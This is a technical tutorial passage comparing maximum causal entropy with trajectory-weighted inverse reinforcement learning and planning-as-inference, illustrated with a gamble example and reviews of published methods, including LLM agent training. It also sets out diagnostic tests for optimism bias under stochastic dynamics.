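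The same thing can happen in everyday control. The vehicle from the previous section, which steers before a random gust of wind, corrects half of its distance from the centre of its lane on average under the causal policy. Suppose a modeller knows the controller's penalty on steering and wants to infer its penalty on distance from the centre. The causal fit recovers the true penalty, while trajectory weighting overstates it by a factor of 1/(1 − σ²), where σ² is the variance of the gusts. At a variance of 0.5, the inferred penalty is twice the true one. At a variance of 1 or more, trajectory weighting can't fit the behaviour at all, because it assumes an agent that expects favourable wind, and no penalty is large enough to make that agent steer so much.

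### The 2010 experiments

The simulated chase in which the causal model predicted actions better than a hindsight model was also an inverse problem, because both models had to learn what the agents wanted. Ziebart and colleagues randomly drew the agents' utilities for sharing a square and the success rates of their moves. Agents stayed in the game after being caught. The researchers then computed optimal policies for a range of planning horizons, assuming that each agent knew the others' utilities and future policies. To make the behaviour less predictable, they drew a horizon at random and took an action from its policy. Neither model had generated the data, which makes the comparison fairer. In some settings, one evader even helped its pursuer corner a more attractive target so that the pursuer would leave it alone.

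An agent's best action depends on the other agents' policies, which the modeller doesn't know either. Ziebart and colleagues cycled through the three agents, fitting one at a time while holding their estimates for the others fixed. This method can settle on a solution that isn't the best, because the problem is no longer convex when it involves the product of several policies.

The hindsight model, which Ziebart and colleagues call a latent CRF, uses the action values of trajectory weighting. These values could be very optimistic because moves could often fail. The model's poorer predictions are direct evidence about behaviour in a small game, but they don't measure the error in each model's inferred utilities.

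Ziebart and colleagues also tested whether the method can learn from poor demonstrations, using a simulated helicopter with linear dynamics and random disturbances. They took the best controller for hovering, added noise to its actions and recorded five flights of 100 steps. They inferred one cost function from these flights with maximum causal entropy and another with maximum margin planning, which looks for a cost function under which the demonstrations cost less than every alternative by a margin. They then built the best controller for each inferred cost function and measured its performance under the true one.

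The margin method did poorly because no cost function makes such noisy flights optimal. The controller based on causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations and often better. With quadratic costs, it is guaranteed to do at least as well. The fitted causal policy matches the demonstrator's features, so it has the same expected true cost. This policy is the best controller for the inferred cost, with random noise added to its actions, and removing that noise cannot raise a quadratic cost. The experiment supports modelling a demonstrator's mistakes as randomness, but it didn't test trajectory weighting, so it provides no evidence about optimism.

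A third experiment used the mechanic who looks for faults in a car. The features of each test or replacement were its cost to the owner, its profit for the mechanic and the time it took. Even with a tenth of the training data, the causal model predicted the mechanic's actions better than a model that counted how often each action had occurred before.

### Inferring a task from a failed attempt

Some goals depend on the whole history, such as "if you get wet, dry off before you recharge". Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) extend the causal method to such goals in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*. A task specification gives reward 1 to trajectories that complete the task and 0 to those that don't. For each candidate specification, the method scales this reward until the causal policy succeeds as often as the demonstrator, then computes how likely the demonstrations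 are under that policy.

Because the reward depends on history, the backward pass has to distinguish every possible past, and the number of pasts grows exponentially with episode length. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia merge pasts that leave the agent with the same prospects, and they skip choices that no longer affect success. A skipped choice among n actions still adds log n to the value, since causal entropy rewards having options even when they don't affect success. With these shortcuts, the running time grows polynomially with episode length.

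They tested the method on an eight-by-eight grid in which the agent slips to the left with probability 1/32. The task was to reach a recharging tile within ten steps while avoiding lava, and to dry off before recharging if the agent had stepped in water. Five of the six demonstrations succeeded, and the other failed because the agent kept slipping. The algorithm had no labels showing which one had failed. It ranked the full task highest, with a log-likelihood 27 above that of random behaviour. The second-ranked candidate, which left out the rule about lava, was 15 above.

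They also compared the causal method with their earlier method, which used trajectory-level entropy. The only demonstration was a failed attempt to reach a recharging tile without touching lava, on a grid with the same chance of slipping. They set the expected success rate to 0.9. The causal method gave the full task more than three times the likelihood of any alternative. The trajectory-level method ranked the full task last, with a log-likelihood of −3.17 relative to random behaviour, which makes it about 24 times less likely than having no goal.

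A person watching the agent would see that it was heading for the right tile when it slipped. An optimistic model largely discounts slips, so a path with slips looks like the path of an agent that wanted something else. This is a single demonstration on a toy grid, chosen to show the difference, but it clearly shows the trajectory-level method attributing the effects of bad luck to the agent's goal.

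### A defence of the original method

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the 2008 model is better than its reputation. They agree that its derivation for stochastic dynamics was heuristic and replace it with a rigorous one. Let q(τ) be the product of the starting and transition probabilities alone. Among all distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's features, the 2008 formula gives the one with the smallest KL divergence from q. They interpret this as choosing the model that agrees best with the dynamics.

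The proof is correct, and it removes the need to assume that randomness has little effect. But the distribution that agrees best with the known probabilities can still differ from them. In the gamble example with a known safe payment, gambles win 13.6% of the time under the fitted distribution, although the modeller knows that the chance is 10%. The fit has to account for the observed number of wins, and the smallest divergence comes from slightly raising the chance of winning as well as changing the rate of gambling.

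As in planning, this problem becomes the maximum causal entropy problem if the distribution must keep the true transition probabilities. Snoswell and colleagues therefore state clearly what the original model does, but their result doesn't justify letting a model of someone's choices change those probabilities.

They also show that the published algorithms for the 2008 model compute its expected features only approximately, and they provide an exact algorithm whose running time grows linearly with the length of the demonstrations. On FrozenLake, a standard test problem in which an agent crosses a slippery four-by-four grid, they measured how much value an agent would lose by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. After 50 demonstrations, the loss summed over states was 55 with the exact algorithm, 634 with the 2008 algorithm and 597 with a 2010 update of the same trajectory-level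 method.

Snoswell and colleagues found that the loss did not fall to zero as they added demonstrations. They traced this to the demonstrator, who followed an optimal policy but reached the goal in only about 82% of episodes because of the ice. When they removed the failed episodes from the data, the loss fell to exactly zero.

We should expect this from a model that treats outcomes as partly chosen, because it counts failures as evidence that the agent did not much want to reach the goal. Filtering out failures isn't a general remedy, since a modeller has to know the goal to recognise a failure. The experiment did not include the causal method, so we can't tell from it how much better that method would have done.

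Snoswell and colleagues also fitted their model to 19,359 taxi trips in Porto, on a map with 292,604 road segments. It predicted routes better than both the 2008 algorithm and the assumption that drivers take the shortest path. The transitions on this map were deterministic, so the result supports exact computation but doesn't favor either entropy over the other.

### The same model in economics

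Economists had been using the causal formula for more than twenty years by 2010. In 1987, John Rust modelled how the maintenance manager of a bus fleet decided when to replace engines. His model includes the unobserved, Gumbel-distributed shifts in preference described earlier, and assumes that they add to the reward and are independent across periods given the observed state. These assumptions lead to the soft Bellman backup, so the manager in the model correctly judges how quickly engines wear out.

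Rawat and Rust call the 2010 method "nearly isomorphic" to models with these assumptions. The estimation procedures are also alike. Rust's nested fixed point algorithm searches for the parameters with the highest likelihood and solves the soft Bellman equation again for each candidate, as the 2010 algorithm does in its backward pass. In 1993, Hotz and Miller avoided most of this computation by first estimating the choice probabilities directly from the data and then using their logarithms to recover differences in action values. The causal modeller used the same approach on a small scale to calculate the prize, going from 0.3775 to −0.5 to 5. Hotz and Miller's method is faster but less precise, because errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into the rewards.

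Economists have also shown that choice data alone cannot determine every reward. A state with n actions has n unknown rewards but only n − 1 independent choice probabilities, so the researcher has to fix one reward in each state. In the gamble example, the fixed reward is the safe payment of 1. If the modeller wrongly assumed that the safe action paid 0, the causal fit would give a prize of −5. This fit would reproduce the person's behaviour perfectly but wrongly imply that the person dislikes winning.

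Watching the same person under different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determine the reward up to a constant. If the chance of winning rose from 10% to 20%, the person would gamble half the time. That extra 0.1 chance of winning would raise the log-odds of gambling by 0.5, so the reward for winning must be 5 higher than the reward for losing, whatever the reward for the safe action.

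The causal fit also assumes that the person knows the true odds, an assumption economists call rational expectations. Someone who values the prize at 2 and believes that the chance of winning is 25% would also gamble 37.75% of the time, but the causal fit would give a prize value of 5. Choices alone reveal only the product of the believed chance and the prize's value. When the reward is known, a researcher can infer the beliefs instead, as Anderson and colleagues did in 2025 for professional tennis players, who presumably want to win their service games.

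### Behaviour without an end

Many demonstrations come from activities with no natural end, such as running a warehouse or shopping every week. A discount factor keeps the total reward finite but makes later behaviour count for less. The alternative is to match each feature's long-run average per step. Wu and colleagues developed a maximum-entropy method of this kind for a single agent in 2023. Alkır and colleagues extend it to their model of large populations, holding the population's observed behaviour fixed while they fit an individual's policy.

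Convexity again depends on the choice of variables. Alkır and colleagues describe a policy by the long-run frequency of each state-action pair. The average features are linear in these frequencies and the causal entropy is concave in them, so when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the remaining problem of finding the weights is convex.

More flexible rewards require the soft Bellman backup. Without discounting, repeating this backup no longer shrinks errors by a fixed factor. One solution is to remove the part of the transition probabilities shared by all states and actions. Suppose every action in every state has at least a 5% chance of sending the agent back to the same starting point. That 5% adds the same amount to the value of every action, so removing it doesn't affect the policy. The remaining probabilities for each action sum to 0.95, so errors shrink as they would with a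 discount factor of 0.95.

Alkır and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge, assuming that every policy eventually settles into stable long-run frequencies whatever the starting state. In simulations of spreading malware and consumer choice, the recovered policies closely matched the demonstrators' policies.

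## Learning from samples and testing for optimism

The backward calculations need the transition probabilities, which an agent often doesn't know. Instead, it has a record of steps in which it took action a in state s, received reward r and ended up in state s'. The optimistic and causal backups differ in how they average over next states, so a method that learns from samples can follow either rule, depending on what it averages.

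### What to average

To learn causal values, the agent averages r + V(s') over the next states it happens to see. After each step it moves its estimate slightly towards the latest sample:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [r + V(s') − Q(s,a)],

where η is a small step size. Fitting Q to the samples by least squares has the same effect, because the number with the smallest average squared distance from a set of samples is their mean. The agent never needs to know the dynamics, since the environment produces each next state as often as its probability dictates.

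Soft Q-learning uses this rule, with V(s') equal to the log-sum-exp of the action values in s'. Soft actor-critic keeps a separate policy and estimates V(s') by drawing an action from it and computing Q − α log π. Both methods therefore learn the soft Bellman backup. In the gamble example, each sample is 5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the estimate settles around 0.5.

Averaging exp(r + V(s')) and then taking the logarithm gives the log-mean-exp backup instead, and the gamble's value becomes 2.756. With one sample in each logarithm, the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves the causal target, r + V(s'). If a program uses two sampled next states in each logarithm and averages the results over many updates, the gamble's value settles at 0.83. The value approaches 2.756 as the number of samples in each logarithm grows.

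Optimism can also come from the choice of training data. In *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017) replay some stored episodes during training. They choose a tenth of the replayed episodes uniformly and the rest with probability proportional to the exponential of a multiple of their total reward. Suppose the multiplier is 1 and half of the stored episodes in the gamble example are gambles. Wins would then make up 89% of the replayed gambles, and an agent that averaged their rewards would value the gamble at 4.46.

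This kind of replay is harmless under deterministic dynamics, where the same actions from the same state always earn the same reward. Under stochastic dynamics, an engineer can safely replay some states and actions more often than others, but cannot safely select among outcomes of the same action based on how good they were.

### An identity along every path

The replay scheme belongs to an algorithm called path consistency learning, which depends on determinism in another way too. When an action leads to a single next state, the causal policy is exp((r + V(s') − V(s))/α). Taking logarithms gives

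V(s) − V(s') = r(s,a) − α log π(a|s).

Adding this up along a path cancels all the values except the first and last. The difference between those two values equals the sum of r − α log π over the path, whichever policy chose the actions. Nachum and colleagues also prove the converse, that the policy and values are optimal if the identity holds for every state and action. They therefore train both by minimising the squared difference between the two sides of the identity, using fresh and stored episodes.

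Under stochastic dynamics, the identity holds only after averaging over next states. In the gamble example, V is 1.474 at the start and −log π is 0.974 for gambling. The right-hand side is 5.974 after a win and 0.974 after a loss, so even the correct policy and values leave errors of 4.5 and −0.5. These errors average to zero because wins are one-ninth as common as losses, but the average squared error is positive.

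*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) works out what squaring does. Without discounting, the result is

E[(r + V(s') − Q)²] = (r + E[V(s')] − Q)² + Var(V(s')).

The first term on the right is the error we want to remove. The variance term is harmless if the values of the next states are fixed. But if training can change those values, it can reduce the loss by making them more alike.

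Suppose winning leads to a state that gives a reward of 5 one step later, losing leads to a state that gives 0, and the program must learn the value of both states. Minimising the total squared error over complete gambles gives 2.75 for the winning state and 0.25 for the losing one, though the gamble still gets the correct value of 0.5. Adding many episodes that start in the winning state keeps that state's value near 5 and raises the gamble's value to 0.91. If the extra episodes start in the losing state instead, the gamble's value falls to 0.26. Unlike the optimism of trajectory weighting, this bias can go in either direction.

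Soft Q-learning usually avoids the bias by computing its targets from an older copy of the values, which it holds fixed during each fit. A program that adjusts both sides at once can instead draw two independent next states and multiply their errors rather than squaring one error. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) points out that this requires a simulator, because logged data don't contain a second draw. The program can also train an auxiliary function that removes the variance, but this turns the minimisation into a harder minimax problem. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the SBEED algorithm as a debiased version of path consistency learning.

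Nachum and colleagues extend their theorems to stochastic dynamics, but acknowledge that the squared error from sampled paths is then biased. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits the simple squared loss to deterministic dynamics and uses a max-min method in the general case. The starting state and final reward can still be random with that simple loss.

### Guided cost learning

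For each candidate reward, the 2008 method of inverse reinforcement learning needs the average features that the reward predicts. Guided cost learning, which Finn and colleagues introduced in 2016, estimates this average from sampled trajectories instead of solving a new planning problem each time. Gleave and Toyer explain that each sample gets the weight

w(τ) = exp(total reward of τ) / q(τ),

where q(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the sampling distribution. After each change to the reward, a few steps of reinforcement learning move the sampling policy towards high reward plus entropy.

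The weights correct for the difference between the sampling policy and the model. Under deterministic dynamics, they all become equal once the sampling policy is optimal, because each trajectory's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its reward.

Under stochastic dynamics, they don't. Suppose the sampling policy for the gamble example is already the causal policy, and the programmer includes only the policy factors in q. A win then gets 148 times the weight of a loss, although the agent took the same action in both cases. After weighting, wins make up 94% of the gambles, as in the reward-weighted trajectory distribution. If the programmer includes the transition probabilities in q but not in the numerator, the share rises to 99%.

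The sampling policy need not be optimistic. If it had fully converged to the causal policy, an unweighted average of its trajectories would give the correct update for maximum causal entropy. Guided cost learning weights the trajectories so that the policy doesn't have to converge fully, but under stochastic dynamics the weights also reintroduce optimism.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

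Fu and colleagues introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning in 2018. It trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's state-action pairs from those of a learned policy. The classifier's estimate that a pair came from the demonstrator is

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)),

where f is a learned function. The policy receives the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. Maximising its expected total is the causal-entropy objective with f as the reward.

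If training succeeds, f equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities, which is Q − V in the causal model. This quantity does not favour lucky outcomes, so the method can imitate behaviour correctly even when the dynamics are stochastic.

Recovering the reward is harder, because f mixes it with the values of later states. To separate them, the method writes

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s),

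and treats g as the reward. Under deterministic dynamics, setting g to the true reward and h to V makes f equal Q − V for every transition. Gleave and Toyer show that the method can then determine a reward that depends only on the state, up to a constant. The proof also requires the dynamics to link all the states through shared predecessors. A grid on which every move leads to a neighbouring square fails this condition, because squares of different colours on a chessboard pattern never share a predecessor. Adding an action that stays put fixes the problem.

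With the same choice of g and h in the gamble example, f would be 3.526 after a win and −1.474 after a loss. The average is −0.974, the correct log-probability of gambling, but the classifier scores each outcome separately. Since the demonstrator and the learned policy face the same odds, a win doesn't help identify which of them gambled. The best classifier therefore gives both outcomes the same score, so h must be the same for winning and losing. The learned policy can match the demonstrator's behaviour even though the inferred reward implies that the demonstrator doesn't care about winning.

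Gleave and Toyer also connect the classifier's loss to the likelihood of the trajectory-level model, but only for undiscounted, deterministic problems and only when f already has the form Q − V. Training doesn't guarantee this form, so they think the theorem helps explain why the method often works but doesn't prove that it converges.

### Language-model agents

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The transition is deterministic because it only appends that token to the text. Any randomness in the choice of token comes from the policy.

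Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *SeeUPO* that transitions become non-deterministic when a model interacts with an environment over several turns, because the environment's feedback becomes part of the state. For example, a search engine may return different results for the same query, and two users may answer the same question differently. But a calculator that always gives the same answer to the same input keeps the dynamics deterministic.

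*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) trains language models to reason by applying a squared path-identity loss to whole responses, and explicitly assumes deterministic transitions. An October 2026 follow-up, *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, says that using whole responses avoids the need for two next-state samples. That explanation is incomplete, because using whole responses removes the intermediate values from the loss but would not remove the randomness in a tool's reply. The loss is safe for arithmetic because the model writes the entire response itself, which makes the transitions deterministic.

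In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) train models that write code, read its output and continue reasoning. Their method learns from comparisons between two complete trajectories. It uses a version of the path identity to replace each trajectory's reward with a sum of log-ratios between the new policy and a reference policy. When replies are random, an extra term remains, which is the difference between the value after the actual reply and the average value over possible replies. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their loss is valid only when transitions are deterministic.

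The gamble example shows what dropping this term can do. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to take either action, and a judge compares gambles with safe payments. Under the standard model of such comparisons, which Xiong and colleagues use, the judge prefers a winning gamble 98.2% of the time and a losing one 26.9% of the time. The trained policy gambles at the average of these rates, weighted by the odds of winning and losing, which is 34.0%. The causal policy gambles 37.8% of the time. If the rare outcome were a loss of 5 instead of a win, the trained policy would gamble 24.2% of the time and the causal policy 18.2%. The training loss gives too little weight to extreme outcomes, good or bad, so falsely assuming determinism doesn't always produce optimism here.

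Developers often exclude the tool's or user's tokens from the training loss. This correctly leaves the transition factors out of the policy, but the final reward still depends on luck in the replies. Methods that maximise average reward over sampled interactions can handle this luck because it averages out, though it still makes training harder. *Turn-PPO* (2025) explains that blocks of outside text add noise when the agent learns to estimate values.

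### Inspecting the formula and code

The quickest test for optimism is to check how the method computes an action's value. A log-sum-exp over actions is normal, but one over next states is a warning sign. Another is a formula that makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward when the dynamics are stochastic. Code may do the same thing less obviously, for example by weighting sampled episodes by the exponential of their reward.

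Recent texts still contain such formulas. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) correctly limits the plain exponential formula to deterministic environments. For stochastic ones, it multiplies the formula by the transition probabilities and chooses the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely. Its section on the method doesn't warn readers that this model changes the odds of chance events. A student who applied the method to the gamble example would infer a prize of 0.35 instead of 5.

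*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2026) starts from the causal objective but gives the reward-weighted trajectory distribution as the behaviour of its optimal policy. This is correct when the dynamics are deterministic. But in the gamble example, the causal policy gambles and wins in 3.8% of episodes, while the paper's formula gives 80.4%. The mistake doesn't necessarily affect the paper's results, because the method trains a network to infer a demonstrator's goal instead of evaluating the formula directly.

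A paper's code can be correct even when its formula is wrong. In *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026) write the formula without transition probabilities and test their method on a grid where a random action replaces the intended one 30% of the time. But they compute a policy by soft value iteration, which is the causal procedure if it averages over next states. If their training code uses this policy and the true dynamics to predict the demonstrator's features, it implements the causal method despite the formula.

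The formula can also be harmless, depending on the environment. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) defines its problem with stochastic transitions and then uses the plain formula, but all its experiments are on a deterministic grid. Its results are therefore free of this kind of optimism, although anyone applying the method to a slippery grid would have to change it.

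### Comparing transition frequencies

If the method produces a distribution over trajectories, one can calculate how often each next state follows each action and compare these frequencies with the true dynamics. In the gamble example, the reward-weighted distribution implies that 94% of gambles win, but only 10% do.

Some programs provide only action values. If the prize is known to be 5 and the action value is 2.756, an ordinary average implies a 55% chance of winning, which is also far too high. This is lower than 94% because the optimistic backup subtracts a penalty for changing the odds. For larger problems, *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) describes how to fit a transition model to given action values. The fitted model generates the next states, so drawing two independent samples is easy.

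Values alone may not determine the transition probabilities, because many sets of probabilities can give the same average when an action has three or more possible outcomes. The test also requires a known reward, since a value of 2.756 is consistent with the true probabilities if the prize is 27.56.

Inverse reinforcement learning can hide the error. The model that inferred a prize of 0.35 implies that 13.6% of gambles win, while the true rate is 10%. Someone who had to estimate the true rate from experience would need almost 300 gambles for this difference to reach two standard errors. Even an exact match between the two rates doesn't show that the inferred reward is right, as the fit with an unknown safe payment and a worthless prize showed.

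### Comparing promised and earned reward

Another test is to calculate the average reward under the method's own trajectory distribution and compare it with the average reward from running the policy in the real environment. In the gamble example, the calculated average for trajectory weighting is 4.17, but the policy's actual average is 0.57. The standard error after 100 episodes would be only 0.14, so the gap would be obvious.

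The predicted reward must exclude the entropy bonus. It also must not come from simulating the policy under the true dynamics, because the result would match the reward the policy actually earns even if the method is optimistic.

A gap doesn't prove that trajectory weighting caused the optimism. An inaccurate model of the environment or a poorly trained value function can also make predictions too optimistic, even when the backup is causal.

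More seriously, the test can miss rare disasters. Suppose an action usually gives a reward of 2 but gives −100,000 one time in 10,000. Its expected reward is about −8, while the log-mean-exp backup gives almost exactly 2. An engineer who tried the action 1,000 times would have a 90% chance of seeing no disaster, and the average reward would then match the backup's value. If the transition probabilities are known, calculating the expected reward exactly avoids this problem.

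### Replacing a sure reward with a lottery

A more direct test of attitudes to chance is to offer the agent a choice between a sure reward and a lottery with the same average. Suppose the temperature is 1, the sure reward is 0.5, and the lottery gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. A causal agent chooses each option half the time. Under trajectory weighting, the lottery has a value of log((1 + e)/2) ≈ 0.620, so the agent chooses it with probability 0.530.

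A difference this small is easy to miss. An engineer who could only watch the agent's choices would need about 1,100 of them for the difference to reach two standard errors. Multiplying all the payments by ten makes the test much more sensitive:

| Method | 0.5 or a fair lottery between 0 and 1 | 5 or a fair lottery between 0 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal entropy | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Joint entropy, true dynamics held fixed | 0.667 | 0.667 |
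| Trajectory weighting | 0.530 | 0.987 |
| Trajectory weighting without transition probabilities | 0.693 | 0.993 |

The entries are the probabilities of choosing the lottery. The test also distinguishes optimism from the preference for noise under joint entropy, because only optimism grows with the stakes.

The lottery should lead to two different states, each with its own reward. If the program treats the lottery as a single action with a random reward, it may average the rewards before exponentiating them. The agent would then look neutral in the test but remain optimistic about transitions elsewhere. Both options should also lead to the same later choices, because a causal agent can prefer the lottery if more choices follow it.

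A demonstrator may deliberately prefer or avoid the lottery. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) infer whole distributions of rewards and train policies that can take risk into account. In most of their experiments, the policy focuses on the worst 5% of returns, so it would favor a sure payment over a lottery with the same average. They point out that methods based on averages can't distinguish two reward distributions with the same mean. A causal method can therefore pass the lottery test and still misrepresent a demonstrator who cares about risk.

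### Lowering the temperature

In the last test, the agent chooses between a safe payment and a gamble whose average payoff is lower but whose best payoff is higher, as in the gamble example. Lowering the temperature should make a causal agent gamble less, whereas an agent using trajectory weighting eventually gambles more.

The gamble needs a lower average payoff because a causal agent also takes a risky action more often at low temperatures if that action is better on average. With the equal-average lottery, dividing the temperature by ten gives the same probabilities as multiplying the stakes by ten, so it adds no new information for these methods.

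Under trajectory weighting, risk-taking doesn't always increase with temperature. In RiskyPath without discounting, the trajectory-level agent takes the shortcut one time in three at essentially every temperature, because the shortcut's best outcome is the same as the sure path's. Checking only for changes with temperature would miss this risk-taking, but comparing predicted rewards with earned rewards would reveal it.

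The engineer also has to recompute the values at each temperature. Many programs have a separate setting that changes how random the final choice is without changing the values. Suppose an optimistic agent learned at temperature 10, where it values the gamble at 0.63 and the safe action at 1. Using that setting to make its choices less random would reduce its gambling, because the safe action has the higher value. Recomputing the values at temperature 1 would instead raise the gamble's value to 2.76 and reveal the optimism.

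For an agent that learns from samples, a lower temperature also reduces exploration. If the agent tries the gamble ten times, it has a 35% chance of never winning, and both backups then give the gamble a value of 0. An optimistic agent would look cautious until its first win. The engineer can avoid this by training the agent at every temperature on the same data, with enough gambles to include some wins.

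## When trajectory weighting is justified, and what can replace it

A method can fail every test for optimism and still suit a particular problem. Trajectory weighting combines two choices that a modeller can make separately. One is whether the model may change the transition probabilities, at a cost equal to the KL divergence from the true ones, or must keep them fixed. The other is whether the objective rewards random actions. In the gamble example at temperature 1, the four combinations give these results:

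| Transition probabilities | Action entropy | Highest score | Probability of gambling | Earned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to change at a KL cost | Rewarded | 2.916 | 0.853 | 0.57 |
| Free to change at a KL cost | Not rewarded | 2.756 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fixed at the true values | Rewarded | 1.474 | 0.378 | 0.81 |
| Fixed at the true values | Not rewarded | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Fixing the transition probabilities removes the optimism, whether or not the objective rewards entropy. If the entropy bonus is dropped but the transitions are still free to change, the optimism remains, and the agent gambles every time because only the bonus made it sometimes choose the safe action.

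### Five kinds of inference

Researchers have used the phrase "planning as inference" for several different calculations, and Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues compare five of them. "MAP" stands for maximum a posteriori, the single most probable answer.

| Kind of inference | What it computes | Score in the gamble example |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Log of the total weight of all trajectories | 2.916 |
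| Planning | Highest exponential utility of any policy | 2.756 |
| Marginal MAP | Highest exponential utility of any fixed list of actions | 2.756 |
| MAP | Log of the largest weight of any one trajectory | 2.697 |
| Marginal with a uniform prior | As marginal, with all actions equally likely beforehand | 2.222 |

All five maximise the average of the total reward plus the log transition probabilities, but each adds a different entropy term. Marginal inference adds the entropy of the actions and the next states. Planning inference adds only the entropy of the next states, which combines with the log transition probabilities to give minus the KL divergence from the true dynamics. Planning inference therefore belongs in the second row of the first table. MAP inference adds no entropy.

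In every problem, planning scores at least as high as marginal MAP, which scores at least as high as MAP and as marginal inference with a uniform prior. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues expect methods that score closer to planning to make better choices in general. This doesn't always hold, because the two versions of marginal inference give the same policy in the gamble example even though their scores differ by log 2.

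All five also favour the gamble. MAP inference, for example, picks the trajectory in which the agent gambles and wins, because the prize of 5 minus the log-probability penalty of 2.303 is more than the safe payment of 1.

### When planning inference is risk-neutral

These scores use a risk parameter λ of 1. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues define planning inference for any positive λ, and with an entropy bonus of weight α the objective becomes

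E_q[total reward] + α H(actions) − (1/λ) KL(transitions),

where the last two terms are sums over the steps, averaged under q. The two choices in the first table are really two adjustable settings. The weight α sets the reward for random actions and 1/λ sets the price of better luck. Trajectory weighting uses one number for both, because it requires 1/λ = α.

Planning inference maximises expected reward only in the limit as λ goes to zero, where the penalty for changing the odds becomes infinite. At any positive λ it is risk-seeking. Without an entropy bonus, the agent in the gamble example switches from always taking the safe payment to always gambling when λ rises above 0.302. With α = 1, planning inference gives the same gambling probabilities as Ito and Kashima's family of objectives with η = −λ, so even a λ of 0.1 raises the probability from the causal value of 0.378 to 0.408.

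A small λ does not protect against every kind of optimism. Some planners use determinisation in hindsight, which means they sample all of an episode's random outcomes in advance, find the best actions for those outcomes, and average the results over many samples. These planners choose actions using information that a real agent would not have, so the average is an upper bound on what the agent can achieve. In the gamble example, such a planner would gamble only when the gamble would win, and would earn 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 on average. An agent that relied on this figure would turn down a sure payment of 1.2 to reach a choice that is worth only 1.

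### Experiments at different levels of randomness

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested the kinds of inference on 5,000 small artificial problems with four time steps. In each, the agent received a reward of 1 if one variable ended in the right state and nothing otherwise. They varied the average entropy of the transitions on a scale from 0 (deterministic) to 1 (completely random). Their method, value belief propagation, approximates planning inference when states consist of many variables and are too numerous to list. At high levels of randomness, it estimated the best achievable utility more accurately and chose better actions than exact versions of the other kinds of inference. At low levels, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better, because value belief propagation's approximation error then mattered more than the choice of inference.

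Marginal inference also chose well when there was little randomness, even though its scores were far off. A small example shows why it does worse when chance plays a larger part. Suppose the left door leads to a room with two buttons, one that always reaches the goal and one that never does. The right door leads to a room where each of two buttons reaches the goal with probability 0.6. An agent should go left and press the button that always works. But marginal inference scores each room as if the agent would press a button at random. It adds up the chances of success over the buttons, which gives 1 for the left room and 1.2 for the right, so it picks the right door.

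Marginal MAP and MAP have a different weakness, since they plan a fixed list of actions. To show this, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues built a problem in which the agent moves among six locations and has to be at the goal on the last step. The agent can also turn a dial that controls how much the outcome of a move depends on choosing the right action for the current location. At the highest setting, the agent can always reach the goal from elsewhere if it chooses its action based on where it is. Reaching the goal at this setting gives a reward of 1, and at any lower setting 0.33. Value belief propagation left the dial alone, waited and earned 1. A strong planner based on marginal MAP spent five moves turning the dial down, so that any move would reach the goal, and earned 0.33. A perfect MAP planner would average about 0.13.

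They also used six sets of problems from a 2011 planning competition, with ten problems in each and episodes of 40 steps. On the four sets that were almost deterministic, with randomness below 0.05, value belief propagation roughly matched the best of the other methods. On the other two, with average randomness of 0.18 and 0.23, it clearly outperformed the marginal MAP planner. A version with an entropy bonus and λ taken exactly to zero, which extends maximum causal entropy to these large problems, gave similar results.

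These experiments provide good evidence that a planner should allow for its own later reactions to chance, but little evidence about optimism. In the artificial problems, the reward is either 0 or 1, so a policy's exponential utility depends only on its probability of success, and the policies rank in the same order for every value of λ. In the competition problems, the methods based on planning inference used a λ of zero or close to it. A test of optimism would need gambles with unequal prizes and a comparison between large and small λ.

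### A correction for action entropy

*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) builds on this result. Active inference is a theory that treats perception and action as the same kind of inference and gives agents a drive to gather information. The paper starts from marginal inference and adds a penalty on the entropy of the actions. It states that this makes the agent maximise expected reward, and that the resulting policy attains the cost it appears to minimise. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* describes the correction in the same way.

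Writing out the terms shows what the penalty can do. At temperature 1 and up to a constant, marginal inference minimises

−E_q[total reward] + KL(transitions) − H(actions).

Adding H(actions) cancels the last term but leaves the KL divergence. The result equals minus the expected reward only if q also keeps the true transition probabilities, which a penalty on action entropy does not ensure. With this correction alone, the agent in the gamble example goes from gambling 85% of the time to gambling every time (the first and second rows of the opening table), and its model still assigns gambles a 94% chance of winning.

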